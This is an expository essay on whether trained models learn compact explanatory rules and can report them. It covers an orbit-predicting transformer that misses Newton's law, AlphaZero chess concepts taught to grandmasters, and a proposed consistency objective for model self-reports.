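In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, a description that predicts the planets' positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits also learns such a law.

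They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position in each sequence. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets had not moved.

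According to Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system and had it predict the rest. The predictions were poor. They next fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on the results. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the distance plays no part.

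When Vafa and colleagues gave a very simple model the true masses, relative positions and velocities, the same search program recovered Newton's law from the model's predictions in all five samples, so the program did not cause the earlier failure.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so the network could hardly have learned that mass from the orbits. This might explain some of the strange formulas, but not all the failures. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers removed the masses from the problem by rescaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong: F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

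The network may nevertheless have learned another compact rule. For example, it could have learned to continue an ellipse, which requires no knowledge of forces and would have been worth reporting in Kepler's time. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test laws already proposed. They conclude that the network relies on rules of thumb that work for one task and fail on others.

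In experiments with the board game Othello, models trained on lists of moves almost always chose legal ones. When the researchers fine-tuned these models to reconstruct the board, the models often put pieces in the wrong places, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. The models' training had rewarded knowing which moves were possible, so a faithful report would describe that knowledge, not the position of every piece.

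The orbit network has no language, but Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 points on a planet's path, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it at the others. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' pre-training data, so they could have stated it correctly while making predictions that did not follow it. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well recognise that the numbers are forces.

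A model can therefore predict accurately without having a simple law to report. If the orbit network could talk and said that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the statement would be correct physics but a hallucinated report of what the network had learned.

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) goes further, arguing that developers have to encourage explanatory structure during training because nobody can extract it afterwards from a model that never acquired it. Besides the orbits, the paper cites mixed results from biology. Researchers have found features in protein models that correspond to binding sites and other well-established concepts. In models of single cells, however, the patterns seem to reflect which genes are active together rather than which genes control others.

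An earlier network did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. This supports the view that the form of the model matters, but it is less encouraging for fields where nobody knows what to build into the model.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that human players lacked.

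They represented a concept as a direction v in AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the continuation it preferred with worse ones that it had considered. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse line, they looked for the v with the smallest total of absolute entries such that

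v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

Such a direction is at least as strong throughout the better line as in the worse one. Keeping the entries of v small favours a direction that uses few of the network's numbers. For some plans the researchers reversed the inequality, because a good plan may work by avoiding something.

The search for concepts in AlphaZero produced many candidates, most of them useless. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero through example positions, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not represent them consistently better than human games did.

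Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle involved. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
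| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which seems too small. Because the score on each concept can only change by a whole number of puzzles, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the improvement is less certain than the paper suggests.

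The grandmasters might also have learned only that the puzzles had surprising answers. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in randomly chosen positions could have settled the question. The researchers ran that comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero but not with people. The weaker version learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions.

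In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. That difference made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

This is good preliminary evidence that people can learn something new from a model's internals, but AlphaZero did not report anything. The researchers found the directions, chose the examples and wrote the descriptions, which their method does not produce. They warn that the descriptions may not fully capture the concepts, and suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as a language model does in fine-tuning, and might have had similar trouble stating what they had learned. Kim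 and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could discuss its ideas with a player, but nobody in these studies has built one.

### Training a model to agree with its stated rule

Pres and colleagues propose using self-report for scientific discovery, with planetary orbits as their example. A model would learn to predict a planet's current position from its past positions, and researchers would test its predictions on new cases. They would then ask the model for the rule behind its predictions in executable form, such as a formula or short program.

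Let xᵢ be the past positions in case i, yᵢ the position that follows and r the rule the model states. The consistency function is

φ = Σᵢ (1[r(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − 1).

Each case adds 0 if the rule gives the right position and −1 if it does not, so a rule that gets 940 of 1,000 positions right scores −60. Positions are continuous, so researchers would also have to decide how close an answer must be to count as right.

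In the simplest version, training would maximize the usual objective plus λ times the expected value of φ, where λ sets the importance of consistency. The model can improve φ by stating a rule that better fits its predictions, or by changing its predictions to fit the rule. Changing its predictions could create the pressure towards simple mechanisms that Posner and colleagues want during training, but it could also lead the model to adopt an easily stated rule that is wrong. Pres and colleagues warn that consistency training can produce such unhelpful solutions, so they would keep the ordinary objective or limit how far the model may drift.

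They also require the rule to be simpler than the predictor, since otherwise the rule would only restate the predictor. φ does not enforce this, so a copied list of positions would score as well as a law on the cases in the list. The requirement is also weak, because a million-line program might be simpler than a network with 109 million weights and still be unreadable. One remedy would be to maximize φ − c · length(r), where c is the number of extra errors that researchers would accept to shorten the rule by one line.

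Another difficulty is that Pres and colleagues generally compare a model's description with its own outputs, which for a predictor as accurate as the orbit network are almost the same as the true positions. Newton's law would therefore score very well, even though the network apparently does not use it. A language model could get the same score by reciting the law from a textbook. A high φ is evidence that a rule describes the planets, which may be all a scientist wants, but it is weak evidence that the rule drives the model's predictions.

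Pres and colleagues report no experiment on this proposal, though other researchers have tested parts of it separately. The orbit network shows that a model can predict accurately. The models in *Connecting the Dots* wrote executable definitions of functions they had learned, but these were simple functions that the researchers had chosen. Guo and colleagues trained models to explain single decisions, and the training in *Self-CTRL* made a model's behaviour fit its stated rules. Combining these methods on data whose rule nobody knows remains untested. Pres and colleagues expect the approach to help only where a compact rule exists and scientists can check it against data.

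### A confirmed discovery

None of these works reports a case in which a model's own statement about its training data gave scientists a new finding that they later confirmed. The chess study comes closest, but the knowledge came from outside analysis rather than from the model's own statements.

One surprising claim that turned out to be true would not be enough to show that a model can report knowledge people lack. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model on its pneumonia records, and the model reports that patients with some common condition die less often than expected. The hospital would have to check the claim in patients whose records the model had never seen. If it tested 100 such claims at a 5 per cent significance level, about five would pass by chance even if all were false.

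The model might also have learned the pattern from a medical journal during pre-training. To test this, the hospital could fine-tune a second copy on the same records with the outcomes shuffled among the patients. If that copy made the same claim, the claim probably did not come from the records. The comparison should also include an ordinary statistical analysis of the original records.
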